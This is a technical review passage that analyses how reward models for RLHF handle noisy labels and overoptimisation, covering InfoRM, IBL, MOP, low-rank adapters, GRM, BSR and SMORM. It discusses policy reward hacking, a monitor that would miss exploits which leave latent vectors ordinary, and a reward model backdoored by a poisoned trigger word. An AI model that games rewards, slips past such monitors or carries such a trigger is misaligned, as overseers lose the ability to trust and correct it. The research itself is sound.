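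A ridge penalty worked better than the rank limit. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the same kind of model, but with weights that could be positive or negative and penalties on the size of the rewards. It reached 72.5% in training and about 67% on held-out comparisons, 3 points above the pretrained model at every rank from 1 to 20. They attribute the difference from LoRe to regularisation rather than capacity, and the similar results across ranks support this. However, they ran LoRe without its optional penalty for moving away from the pretrained head, although this matches the objective in the original paper.

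Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, and found that the whole gain came from the average. Removing the personal deviation changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, which is within the noise. Removing it also made no difference for users with more than 250 comparisons, or when the model was trained without the penalty on personal deviations. For new users, learning personal weights from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because the weights fitted noise. On PRISM, too, a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a reward fitted to someone else.

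To check whether the method had missed real differences, Eldagla and colleagues tested it on 60 artificial users with known and often opposite tastes. Personal rewards got 91% of comparisons right, compared with 52% for a single shared reward. They also inserted an artificial preference into the PRISM features, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. These results suggest the method can find strong personal differences with this amount of data, but it may miss weaker ones or ones that the features represent in another way.

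The frozen features are a particular concern because they come from a reward model trained to give one score for everyone, and that training may have discarded the details on which people differ (own reasoning). Inserting a preference into the features bypasses the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a method that avoids frozen features by fine-tuning all of a small language model (0.6 billion parameters). The method also infers a probability distribution over each user's weights, which seems sensible when there are only a few comparisons.

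People's tastes may also be consistent without following a few fixed directions. Someone might want short answers to factual questions and long answers about their health. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that length and complexity influence many disagreements, since that finding doesn't show that the same person takes the same side every time.

The tests with artificial users also showed a drawback of LoRe's non-negative weights. With one shared reward, LoRe can't represent two people with opposite tastes, and it scored 51%. When weights could also be negative, a model with one shared reward scored 89%, about the same as LoRe with two. The number of shared rewards needed therefore depends on the constraint on the weights as well as on how much people differ.

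### Predicting tastes from attributes

Lee and colleagues' method, LoCo-RLHF, uses information about the user, such as age or education. Its reward is xᵀΘφ, where x holds the user's attributes, φ holds the answer's features, and Θ is the rank-r matrix from the variance calculation, with about (d_x + d_φ)r parameters instead of d_x·d_φ. Factorising Θ still gives r shared rewards, but the attributes determine each user's weights, so a new user doesn't have to compare any answers first.

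Lee and colleagues motivate the method with the question "What is a star?". A scientifically minded adult may want an answer about plasma and gravity, while a small child needs something simpler. If most labels come from college students, a single reward model will suit students even when the developers intend the system for children. A model that includes age can correct for this if the data show how preferences vary with age.

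After estimating Θ, the method projects the problem onto the r estimated directions. It calculates how uncertain each reward is, including the uncertainty about the directions, and chooses the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate of reward. In simulations and on PersonalLLM, this policy came closer to the best possible reward than existing methods did. It also remained stable when the researchers added artificial noisy features, while the other methods got worse. This is encouraging evidence for the rank limit, although the test added irrelevant features rather than wrong labels, which are a different problem.

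Attributes can explain only part of the disagreement. The model uses the same reward function for two people of the same age and education, however much their tastes differ. This in effect pools their labels, so preferences can still form cycles within a group (own reasoning).

### Principal components as separate rewards

Luo and colleagues also use the principal components they extracted from feature differences as rewards shared across users. Their method, Decomposed Reward Models, keeps the first 100 components. To adapt to a new user, it calculates the logistic loss L_i of each component i on a few of that user's comparisons and gives the component a weight proportional to e^(−L_i). The components stay fixed, so the user's few labels determine only the weights.

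They tested the method on a benchmark of context-dependent preferences in five categories, including humour and scientific rigour. With five examples from each category, accuracy rose from 71.4% for a single trained head to 90.0% on features from a Gemma-2B reward model, and from 84.4% to 93.1% with Llama3-8B. On RewardBench, with 15 examples per category, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 81.4% with Gemma but only from 87.1% to 88.5% with Llama.

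Much of the improvement with Gemma came from adapting to the category. A hundred random directions, weighted in the same way, scored 84.8% on the context-dependent benchmark, achieving over 70% of the gain (own arithmetic). With Llama, the better of two sets of random directions scored 87.5%, so the principal components contributed more there.

Using features from an ordinary language model instead of a reward model is a harder test, which the one-component results lacked. With features from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, adapted components scored 79.6% on the context-dependent benchmark and 83.0% on RewardBench, compared with 74.6% and 75.9% for a trained head. These are relative gains of about 7% and 9%. The paper's text gives 26% and 7.8%, but its table shows that those are the gains over random directions. The components are useful even when the encoder hasn't learned to predict rewards,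 although the results don't separate the benefit of the components from that of adaptation.

Choosing the number of components involves a trade-off between bias and variance. Performance stopped improving beyond about 100 components. With only three examples, performance was unstable and sometimes better with fewer components, probably because three examples are too few to determine the right weights for many components.

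Each "user" in these tests is a category of comparisons, and its labels probably follow one criterion more consistently than a person's would. The result therefore shows that five examples can identify a criterion such as humour. A person's tastes are harder to identify, and Eldagla and colleagues' results suggest that five choices often aren't enough.

### One policy for everyone

Personal rewards avoid cycles only if each person has their own policy or is given answers selected for them. If everyone shares one policy, developers still have to combine the rewards. Averaging them gives each answer a single score, which removes every cycle, but the result depends on the scale of each person's reward.

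In the Bradley–Terry model, the scale of a person's rewards reflects how consistently they choose. Suppose one person chooses A over B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward margin of 3, and another chooses B over A 73% of the time, a margin of 1. The average favours A by a margin of 1, although the two people are evenly split. The more consistent person has three times as much influence without necessarily caring more about the answer (own calculation). Developers could rescale the rewards to give everyone equal influence, but they would be making a decision about whose preferences count that can't be settled from preference labels.

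## Reward models with an information bottleneck

Miao and colleagues designed InfoRM, the reward model with a noisy bottleneck introduced earlier, to prevent overoptimisation. One of their experiments used training data with a quarter of the labels flipped, which tests whether limiting information helps when labels are wrong.

### From an answer to a score

In InfoRM, a linear layer converts the language model's final representation into the means and standard deviations of 128 latent dimensions. A small multilayer network then scores a random vector z drawn from them. For each comparison, training minimises

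−log σ(r(z_chosen) − r(z_rejected)) + β · (KL_chosen + KL_rejected).

Each KL term measures how far that answer's distribution of z is from a standard normal. The coefficient β sets the strength of the information limit and is unrelated to the KL coefficient in policy training, which has the same symbol.

The loss comes from a goal stated in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

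I(X; Z) = E[log p(x, z) / (p(x)p(z))].

It is zero for independent variables, and seeing the result of a fair coin toss gives log 2, or 0.69 nats. Let X be the two answers in a comparison, Z their latent vectors and Y the label. Miao and colleagues want to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β · I(X; Z | Y).

The first term is what the latent vectors reveal about the label. The second is what they reveal about the answers beyond the label. Nobody can compute either term exactly for text, so training uses a bound on each:

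I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(Y | Z)]

I(X; Z | Y) ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ E[KL(p(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))].

Here q is the preference probability that the reward model predicts, and H(Y) is the uncertainty of the labels, which training can't change. Raising the first bound therefore means lowering the ordinary logistic loss. The second bound overstates the information because it compares each answer's Gaussian with a standard normal instead of the true average distribution of z. Together, the two bounds form the variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues published in 2016.

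### What the noise limits

InfoRM penalises precision, whereas a plain linear bottleneck can pass on a number exactly without penalty. If the mean of one latent dimension is normally distributed across answers, with s times the variance of the noise, the lowest average penalty at any scale is ½ log(1 + s) nats per answer. This is 0.35 nats when the noise has the same standard deviation as the means, and 2.3 nats when its standard deviation is a tenth as large (own calculation).

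The limit therefore constrains the model, but it doesn't necessarily change which features the reward depends on. As with a plain bottleneck, the encoder can compute the reward itself and pass it through a single dimension. Suppose true margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5. A perfect reward model would then match about 73% of labels, which is close to InfoRM's accuracy on HH-RLHF. Averaged over the random draws, the reward that minimises InfoRM's loss has about 99% of its true scale at β = 0.001, 92% at β = 0.01 and 30% at β = 0.1 (own calculation, with Gaussian latents). Every feature's contribution shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of answers stays the same. In this idealised case, the bottleneck discards only information that an ordinary reward model would not use.

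Noisier labels make the penalty relatively stronger. If 25% of the labels in this example were also flipped, the best solution at β = 0.1 would be to give every answer the same reward. But InfoRM learned a useful reward in a simulation with that flip rate, so the effective penalty there was probably weaker than the formula with β = 0.1 implies. A smaller β or a penalty averaged over dimensions could explain this.

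The penalty doesn't rule out memorisation either. An encoder that has memorised the training labels only needs to pass on to the head whether an answer was the chosen one. One dimension is enough, with means of +0.87 and −0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At β = 0.1 this adds a penalty of 0.14 per comparison, and the total loss can be below 0.20. In the example above, the best model that doesn't memorise has a loss of about 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 from giving every answer the same reward (own calculation). InfoRM's loss thus strongly favours memorisation if the encoder can memorise the labels.

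Miao and colleagues trained their reward models for only one epoch to prevent overfitting, which is probably the stronger protection. Noise may still help within that epoch by changing what the encoder learns first, an effect the calculation does not include.

They also cite a theorem that bounds the gap between training and test error in terms of √(log I(X; Z)). Because of the logarithm, reducing I(X; Z) from 100 nats to 10 lowers the bound by only 29%. Below 1 nat, the logarithm is negative and has no real square root, so the formula can't be right as printed (own calculation). The theorem gives little reason to expect a large benefit from compression.

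### The simulation with flipped labels

In the simulation, a gold reward model built on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, replaced human judgement. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated two answers to each of about 20,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold model ranked each pair. Miao and colleagues made a second version of this preference dataset with 25% of the labels wrong. They trained proxy reward models of three sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, then optimised the Pythia policy against them with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

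With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, and flipped labels made this worse. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout, with or without flipped labels. The researchers plot these results but don't give numbers for the size of the difference. Switching to InfoRM also raised the final gold score more than enlarging the ordinary reward model did. When they trained the policy on Flan, a different set of instructions, InfoRM's results stayed fairly stable, while the ordinary model's worsened sharply.

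They also added a KL penalty to policy training with the ordinary reward model, using the data with flipped labels. Raising the coefficient improved the gold score up to about 0.001 and then reduced it. InfoRM did better at every setting they show.

This is the most direct evidence that an information bottleneck helps when labels are wrong. But the ordinary reward model also led to overoptimisation when no labels were flipped, so InfoRM's advantage can't come entirely from handling label noise. The gold scores also don't show how many of the flipped labels each reward model reproduced. A direct test of the denoising claim would compare the models' predictions on the flipped training pairs and repeat the experiment at several flip rates.

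### Policies trained on human labels

Miao and colleagues then trained reward models on human comparisons, starting from Vicuna-7B. They used HH-RLHF for dialogue and Reddit posts for summarisation. They used GPT-4 to judge the resulting policies, presenting each pair of answers in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM's policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the ordinary policy, lost 12.0% and tied the rest. When the ordinary policy had a KL penalty, InfoRM won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. InfoRM also beat an ensemble of reward models, by 43.1% to 23.8%. Its narrowest result was on AlpacaFarm instructions against WARM, a method that averages the weights of several reward models. InfoRM won 30.3% of those comparisons and lost 29.2%, effectively a draw, but it needed only one reward model.

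The researchers tested latent dimensions of 32, 64 and 128 and β values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The best results came at 128 dimensions and β = 0.1, the highest values tried. One would expect a narrower bottleneck to do better if having few dimensions were what protected the reward model. The benefit of a high β suggests that the penalty matters, not only the extra layers InfoRM adds.

The win rates come from GPT-4 rather than human judges, and the researchers acknowledge that the judging prompt affects them. In their other analyses, they also used GPT-4 to identify "hacked" answers, prompting it to look for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance. It would therefore miss a confident, concise answer that contains a false claim.

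### IBL and MOP

In October 2025, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the method to policy training. They had noticed that answers GPT-4 marked as hacked lay far from ordinary answers in InfoRM's latent space. Their new penalty, Information Bottleneck Latent regularisation (IBL), discourages the policy from producing such outliers. They compute the mean m and covariance Σ of the latent vectors for the reference policy's answers, and train the policy to maximise

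r − γ · D, where D = √((z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)).

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a vector is given the normal variation in each direction. A shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in a direction where ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 1, but five standard deviations where it is 0.1. Unlike the usual KL penalty, IBL does not restrict the policy's wording as long as the latent vector remains ordinary. In the experiments, γ = 0.1 worked best.

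In 128 dimensions, an ordinary answer is already about 11.3 from the mean and loses about 1.1 in reward, while an answer at distance 20 loses 2.0. If the head were linear, moving a distance D from the mean could raise the reward by at most D times the reward's standard deviation among reference answers. With γ below that standard deviation, moving in the most rewarding direction would add more reward than the penalty removes, at any distance. IBL would mainly discourage movement in directions that add little reward for their distance (own derivation). A nonlinear head could change this, since its reward may level off.

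Miao and colleagues also derive IBL from pessimism, the strategy of optimising the lowest reward plausible given the data. The proof assumes a linear reward on fixed features and treats the two answers in a comparison as independent. In practice both answers respond to the same prompt, so their features probably share a component that cancels in the comparison. The labels then contain less information about some feature directions than the variation between answers suggests (own reasoning).

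Their second addition is a diagnostic, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). If the reference answers' latent vectors are Gaussian in d dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distance D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. MOP is the share of the policy's answers that are so far out that, under this distribution, a greater distance would have a probability below a threshold such as 1%. In 128 dimensions, the 1% threshold corresponds to a distance of about 13.0 (own calculation). With the ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in policy training and later rose sharply. Stopping training at the rise produced a better policy than the usual KL penalty did.

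MOP is useful for monitoring because it needs no gold reward model. It is less useful for showing that IBL works, because IBL trains the policy to reduce the distance that MOP measures. Even without IBL, MOP can only detect changes that InfoRM's encoder represents, so it would stay low if the policy exploited a flaw without making the latent vector unusual.

### Separating the bottleneck from IBL

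The 2025 experiments used four base models, HH-RLHF for reward training, and GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the first policy's win rate minus its loss rate against the second, in percentage points, calculated here from the published win rates. Each cell lists the result for HH-RLHF's helpfulness prompts first, then the result for its harmlessness prompts.

| Base model | InfoRM over ordinary reward model | InfoRM over ordinary model with KL penalty | InfoRM with IBL over InfoRM alone |
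|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 44.6 / 56.0 | 54.5 / 6.5 | 4.0 / 22.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9 / 59.1 | 61.4 / 4.7 | 12.1 / 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.7 / 63.8 | 47.4 / −8.1 | 3.4 / 15.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 20.4 / 62.7 | 51.0 / −2.2 | 5.0 / 25.7 |

On helpfulness, nearly all of the improvement comes from the bottleneck rather than IBL. On harmlessness, InfoRM alone is far better than an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty, but only about as good as one with it, and slightly worse for Qwen and Llama3. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that InfoRM still showed some reward hacking on these prompts. InfoRM with IBL beats the ordinary model with a KL penalty for all four base models. Since IBL acts on the policy and leaves the reward model unchanged, that gain isn't evidence that the bottleneck resists noisy labels.

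The mixture of training prompts also affects the results. These experiments used equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts in policy training. In a second setting with twice as many helpfulness prompts, InfoRM led the KL baseline on harmlessness by 33 points. The figures for that setting almost exactly match the 2024 paper's dialogue results, which suggests that InfoRM's earlier success on harmlessness depended partly on an easier mixture.

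Accuracy tests evaluate the reward model separately from policy training. On HH-RLHF's own test sets, InfoRM and the ordinary model were within 0.5 points of each other in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, Llama3 on harmlessness, InfoRM scored 72.8% and the ordinary model 70.3%. On data unlike the training set, InfoRM was more accurate in all 16 comparisons. Its lead ranged from 1.2 points with Qwen to 3.8 with Llama2 on RewardBench, and from 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench. The paper gives no error margins for these figures. They are more consistent with a modest improvement in generalisation than with a large reduction in memorised noise, because the latter should also have improved accuracy on new HH-RLHF pairs. But the test labels are noisy too, which would hide part of such an improvement.

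### The confound with reward scale

Shrinking rewards can make a policy look more robust even if the reward model is no better. With a KL penalty, smaller rewards act like a larger KL coefficient. Without one, they can still slow training unless the software rescales them. The policy may then have changed less after the same number of steps, and so overoptimised less.

A fair test therefore needs an ordinary reward model whose rewards are scaled to vary as much as InfoRM's on the same answers. InfoRM's architecture with β = 0 would be another useful baseline. Neither paper lists either baseline.

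Some results count against scale as the whole explanation. In the 2024 paper, InfoRM beat ordinary reward models at every KL coefficient tested, from 0.0001 to 0.1, and changing this coefficient has much the same effect as changing the reward's scale. InfoRM also won at other learning rates for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Scale alone cannot explain InfoRM's better accuracy on unfamiliar data, because changing the scale does not change how responses are ranked.

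But InfoRM may not shrink all rewards uniformly. Its head is nonlinear, and noise can make the head's output level off for extreme answers, which would reduce the rewards for the outliers that a policy might exploit. This could help, but a penalty on large rewards might have the same effect without a bottleneck. Comparing the two would be especially useful because, on harmlessness, an ordinary reward model with a suitable KL penalty already did about as well as InfoRM.

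### Spurious features that predict the labels

The bottleneck is meant to remove information that is irrelevant to human preferences, but the labels are the only evidence of relevance available during training. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time merely because it is longer. Length then provides 0.02 nats of information about each label (own calculation), and the first term of InfoRM's objective rewards the model for keeping that information.

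Miao and colleagues report that InfoRM reduces length bias, based on their finding that policies trained with it wrote shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model on a dozen datasets. They compared the policies at the same training steps, so smaller effective updates under InfoRM could account for part of the difference. A direct test would lengthen answers without changing their quality and measure how much the reward rises.

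Outside researchers have made the same objection. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, argue that general compression "cannot guarantee the mitigation of inductive biases", since nothing in InfoRM's objective restricts the biased attribute. Their method, DIR, asks the developer to name an attribute such as length, format or flattery. A second network learns to predict from the reward model's representation how the two answers differ in that attribute, and the reward model learns to make this prediction harder. DIR can also remove nonlinear relationships, but only for biases the developer has named. If length sometimes reflects useful detail, removing all information about length would also remove some information about quality.

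Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to reduce bias without having to specify it in advance. Their model, CausalRM, encodes the original representation as two noisy latent vectors and computes the reward from only the first, "causal" vector. Training also requires that the two vectors together suffice to reconstruct the original representation, which keeps the model from simply discarding information. An adversarial network is trained to predict preferences from the second vector, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. The researchers report that CausalRM is less sensitive to length and flattery than earlier methods and leads to better policies after reinforcement learning.

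However, the split of information between the two vectors still depends on the labels. If length predicts the labels, leaving it in the second vector helps the adversary, so training encourages the encoder to move it into the first, where it affects the reward (own reasoning). Distinguishing a cause of human preference from something that merely accompanies it requires information beyond the comparisons, such as pairs that differ only in length.

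## Adapter rank and competing regularisers

The most direct test of a rank limit is to train the same network at several ranks on data with some wrong labels and see which versions reproduce the errors. Steele did this with LoRA adapters to check the theorems on capacity and timing discussed earlier. The networks were text and image classifiers, not reward models.

### Rank and wrong labels in classification

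Steele fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic (the AG News dataset) and film reviews by sentiment (IMDB), and trained a small network on two image datasets. In one experiment on AG News, Steele trained adapters of ranks 2 to 64 for 50 epochs, with 0, 20, 40 or 60% of the labels wrong. With no wrong labels, every rank fitted more than 99% of the training set. With wrong labels, ranks 2 and 4 did not fit the training set perfectly, while ranks 32 and 64 fitted it almost perfectly even when 40% of the labels were wrong.

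A low rank can therefore limit memorisation over many epochs. But 50 epochs is far more than the one or two that developers typically use for reward models, and this experiment measured only the fit to the training labels. Even the rank-2 adapter probably memorised some labels, because the highest test accuracy Steele reports for AG News is 91.66%, well below 99%, although that figure comes from a model trained with wrong labels.

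In a separate sweep with 30% of labels wrong, a rank of about 8 worked best. Steele doesn't report the accuracy at the other ranks and leaves a thorough comparison with full fine-tuning to future work.

Steele also used rank to find the wrong labels. The method, RACT, trains a rank-4 and a rank-16 adapter on the same data and compares their losses on each example. If the high-rank adapter fits a label much better than the low-rank one, it has probably memorised that label, so RACT flags the label as wrong. It can then retrain the low-rank adapter on the remaining examples. With 30% of AG News labels wrong, RACT found 91.1% of the wrong labels, and 91.1% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

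However, removing the flagged labels didn't improve accuracy. RACT scored 91.46% on AG News, compared with 91.53% for ordinary training, and 86.47% on IMDB, compared with 88.01%. Its detection score also fell to 78.7% with 20% of labels wrong and 82.2% with 40%, in single runs.

A simpler method might have found about as many label errors. Suppose a model predicts the correct topic 91.5% of the time on examples it was not trained on, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three topics. Flagging every label that differs from the model's prediction would give an F1 score of about 84% at a flip rate of 20%, 90% at 30% and 93% at 40% (own calculation). Comparing two ranks would beat this only at 30%, and by less than two percentage points.

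Preference labels are harder to check because a reward model agrees with far fewer of them. If a reward model matched 73% of unaltered labels and 30% of the labels were then flipped, flagging every label it disagreed with would give an F1 score of about 62%, compared with 46% for flagging every label in the dataset (own calculation). RACT also needs a high-rank adapter that has memorised errors, and a single epoch of training may not produce one.

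### Rank sweeps on preference data

A brief search found no study that trained reward models at several ranks and several label-flip rates, though one may exist. The closest rank sweep is in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), which adapts a text-embedding model so that distances between texts reflect preferences rather than topics. The paper uses the Bradley–Terry loss on 750 examples and adds no label noise. Mean accuracy on eleven test datasets was 67.6% at rank 4, 68.3% at 8, 68.7% at 16, 67.1% at 32 and 63.8% at 64. The researchers conclude that the higher ranks had more free parameters than 750 examples could constrain.

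The sweep also changed how fast the adapters learned. LoRA implementations usually multiply the update by a scaling factor s:

W = W₀ + s·BA.

B starts at zero, and the first step of Adam, a common optimiser, moves every entry of B by about the same amount. Each of the r directions contributes about equally, so the first change in the output is proportional to r·s. For plain gradient descent, it is proportional to r·s² (own derivation). The embedding experiment kept s at 3 for every rank, so with either optimiser, the first step changed the rank-64 adapter's output about 16 times as much as the rank-4 adapter's. The drop at rank 64 could come from steps that were too large, and with one run per rank, the smaller differences could be chance.

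Results for DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, show the opposite trend. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) trained models to refuse requests outside a given task. As rank rose, DPO improved steadily on sentiment analysis and slightly on summarisation. Those experiments had no added label noise either.

There is one informative comparison on actual reward models, though it was made for a different purpose. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and trained either with LoRA at rank 32 or with the encoder frozen, which amounts to an update of rank zero. It tests both on held-out pairs from the training source, Unified-Feedback, and on two other sets of comparisons.

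| Training comparisons | Unified-Feedback: frozen / rank 32 | HHH-Alignment: frozen / rank 32 | MT-Bench: frozen / rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2% / 66.1% | 68.8% / 65.1% | 67.6% / 67.7% |
| 40,000 | 63.9% / 68.8% | 68.6% / 70.3% | 68.2% / 69.1% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% / 72.1% | 66.4% / 73.4% | 69.5% / 71.2% |

The frozen encoder gained almost nothing from 50 times as much data, while the rank-32 adapter's advantage over it grew on every test, as the bias–variance argument predicts. Freezing clearly helped only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 comparisons. The frozen encoder had a nonlinear head and the adapter had a linear one, so rank was not the only difference between the two models.

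### Staying close to the pretrained features

Yang and colleagues blame the poor result with 8,000 comparisons on distorted features. A new reward head starts with random weights, so its first gradients push the encoder in arbitrary directions and can damage what it learned in pretraining. Their method, GRM, keeps the language model's original text-prediction head alongside the reward head. Both heads read the same features, and the loss becomes

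(1 − λ)·L + λ·L_text, with L_text = −log σ(0.1 · log π(chosen | x)).

L is the usual logistic loss on comparisons, and π is the probability that the text-prediction head gives to the chosen answer. The default λ is 0.01. For a 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token, L_text is about 20 and adds 0.2 to the loss, which is substantial next to a typical logistic loss of about 0.6 (own calculation, summing log-probabilities over tokens).

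The GRM paper derives its extra term from a game in which an adversarial policy seeks high rewards. In the derivation, the reward model determines that policy, but GRM replaces the policy with a separate text-prediction head. The theory therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

GRM did better than the ordinary reward model at every data size. With 8,000 comparisons, it reached 69.0%, 71.9% and 69.8% on the three tests. With 40,000, it raised HHH-Alignment accuracy from 70.3% to 78.7% and, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, raised the RewardBench average from 68.2% to 78.4%.

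The ordinary models in these experiments also used rank-32 adapters, so GRM improved on models that already had a rank limit. In a further test, Yang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in a set of 20,000 and optimised policies against the resulting rewards. With most of the ordinary models, overoptimisation was worse than it had been without the flips. With GRM, the gold score peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards. Rank 32 alone was evidently not enough protection in this setting, although the test doesn't show whether rank 4 would have done better.

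GRM's extra term, L_text, has an advantage when labels are wrong. With a flipped label, L_text only trains the model to predict the worse answer, which is still ordinary text. A variant that used DPO as the extra term would learn the wrong preference a second time (own reasoning). With 40,000 comparisons, that variant reached only 71.6% on HHH-Alignment.

Zhang and colleagues found GRM unstable in training and sensitive to λ. Yang and colleagues had reported a steady rise in GRM's gold score in their policy experiment. In a similar experiment with the same gold reward model, Zhang and colleagues saw the score rise quickly and then decline.

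### Centring the rewards

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute poor generalisation to the size of the hidden states, the feature vectors h that the head reads. With a linear head, the reward is

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between w and h. Training lowers the loss by increasing margins, so at least one of these factors has to change. In their experiments, ‖w‖ stayed close to its starting value of 1. The gradient on w is proportional to the difference between the two answers' hidden states, which is small at first, and by the time that difference has grown, larger margins have shrunk the gradient. Most of the increase therefore has to come from the hidden states. The distance between the chosen and rejected answers' hidden states grew during training and became more uneven, with a long tail of very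 large values. Hong and colleagues compare this to overconfidence in ordinary classifiers, whose outputs can keep growing after they have learned the right classes.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty on the average reward r̄ of all the chosen and rejected answers in a training batch:

L + λ·r̄².

BSR reportedly narrowed the spread of hidden-state norms and raised accuracy on RM-Bench by more than 5%. A policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter BSR reward model wrote 40% shorter answers and gained 7% in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers.

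The formula doesn't penalise large margins, however. A model that gives every chosen answer a reward of 10 and every rejected answer −10 has an average of zero and pays nothing. For batches of B randomly chosen pairs, the expected penalty is

μ² + Var(m)/B,

where m is the average of the two rewards in a pair and μ is the average of m over all pairs (own derivation). BSR thus mainly discourages a shift shared by all rewards and, more weakly, differences in the general level of reward between prompts. Neither affects any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. A reward model can still fit a wrong label with any margin, provided that the two scores balance.

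BSR may still improve the features indirectly by discouraging growth unrelated to preferences. But its success doesn't prove that the spread of norms caused the original problem. Halving every hidden state would halve the spread without changing any ranking, so the spread alone can't explain wrong rankings. The main experiments used the gold reward model ArmoRM to supply the true preferences, and the problem appeared without any deliberately added errors.

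A rank limit would do little to reduce this spread. The loss pushes the chosen answer's hidden state along w and the rejected answer's along −w, so the spread can grow along a single direction. A rank-one update to the last layer can add any multiple of w to a hidden state, depending on the answer (own reasoning). InfoRM's penalty, by contrast, increases as differences grow relative to the noise.

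### Attribute scores and unstable features

Zhang and colleagues suspect that a label saying only which answer won can't teach a reward model finer differences in quality. Their method, SMORM, adds a second linear head that predicts ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. It minimises

L + E‖Vᵀh − s‖²,

where V holds the second head's weights and s the attribute ratings. The two parts of the loss can use different prompts and answers. With Gemma-2B, SMORM's ordinary reward head scored 72.8% on RewardBench after training on 400,000 comparisons, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary reward model. With 40,000 comparisons the scores were 71.0% and 64.2%.

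SMORM works almost in the opposite way to a rank limit. A reward head needs only one direction in the representation, but if five attributes vary independently, predicting them with a linear head requires at least five. The method reduces variance by giving the encoder more information rather than restricting it to fewer directions (own reasoning). The extra information also makes the comparison with the ordinary model uneven, because SMORM had either 240,000 answers rated by GPT-4 or 20,000 rated by people, and the ordinary model had neither. A fairer baseline would train the ordinary model on additional preference comparisons derived from the attribute ratings.

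Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high ordinary reward guarantees a minimum average attribute score, but only up to a constant. The theorem assumes bounded features, so the attribute score already has a minimum. The guarantee is useful only if the constant is small, which the theorem doesn't establish.

A method based on sparse autoencoders removes the influence of particular features after training. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses this list to find "unstable" features, whose values shift when an answer's wording changes but its substance does not. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote the words the reward was most sensitive to until the reward model's preference reversed. In another, the researchers appended a warning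 to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one.

A small classifier detected the reworded pairs in HH-RLHF with 92 to 95% accuracy from the sparse features across four reward models, compared with 51 to 56% from ordinary hidden states. The sparse features had an advantage because the autoencoder applies a nonlinear function to each token before averaging, while the ordinary states were averaged directly, which can cancel out information about individual words (own reasoning).

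The researchers tried to correct the scores either by suppressing the features that the changes activated most or by learning an adjustment to the reward from all the sparse features. On HH-RLHF, the learned adjustment restored the right preference in 81 to 100% of the pairs with added phrases, but in only 21 to 65% of the reworded ones. The experiments changed the inputs rather than the labels, so they provide little evidence about random labelling errors. The closest case was a reward model trained on data with 10% poisoned examples, which made it reverse its preference whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Suppressing the affected features restored 95% of those preferences. Random errors have no common trigger, so there may be no small set of features to suppress.

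Developers need examples of each kind of change to use this method. *reWordBench* (2025) describes a training penalty based on paraphrases and reports that it also made reward models more robust to changes very different from paraphrasing.

| Method | What it restricts | Failure it targets | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter | Directions in which weights can change | Memorised labels | None |
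| GRM | Drift from pretraining | Distorted features | The original text-prediction head |
| BSR | Average reward in a batch | Extreme rewards and uneven hidden states | None |
| SMORM | Features, which must also predict attributes | Blindness to finer differences in quality | Attribute ratings |
| Sparse autoencoder | Particular features | Preferences that change with wording | Examples of altered answers |

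### A fair test of rank

An experiment on rank should compare a frozen encoder, several adapter ranks and full fine-tuning, each trained at several label-flip rates. If low rank helps by resisting wrong labels, its advantage should grow with the flip rate. An equal advantage at every flip rate would suggest that low rank helps in some other way, such as by distorting the pretrained features less.

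All versions should train for the same number of steps, because a second pass over the data makes memorisation easier. Equal steps aren't sufficient, though, because an adapter that learns slowly will have memorised less at any given step, whatever its rank. Steele set s to 16/r, which under Adam makes the first steps about equal, but learning speeds can differ later. Researchers should therefore tune the learning rate for each rank. They could also compare models at the point where each fits the same share of correctly labelled training pairs, and count how many flipped labels each reproduces. A model with 70% accuracy on new pairs would reproduce about 30% of the flipped labels through ordinary mistakes (own calculation), so only a rate above that indicates memorisation.

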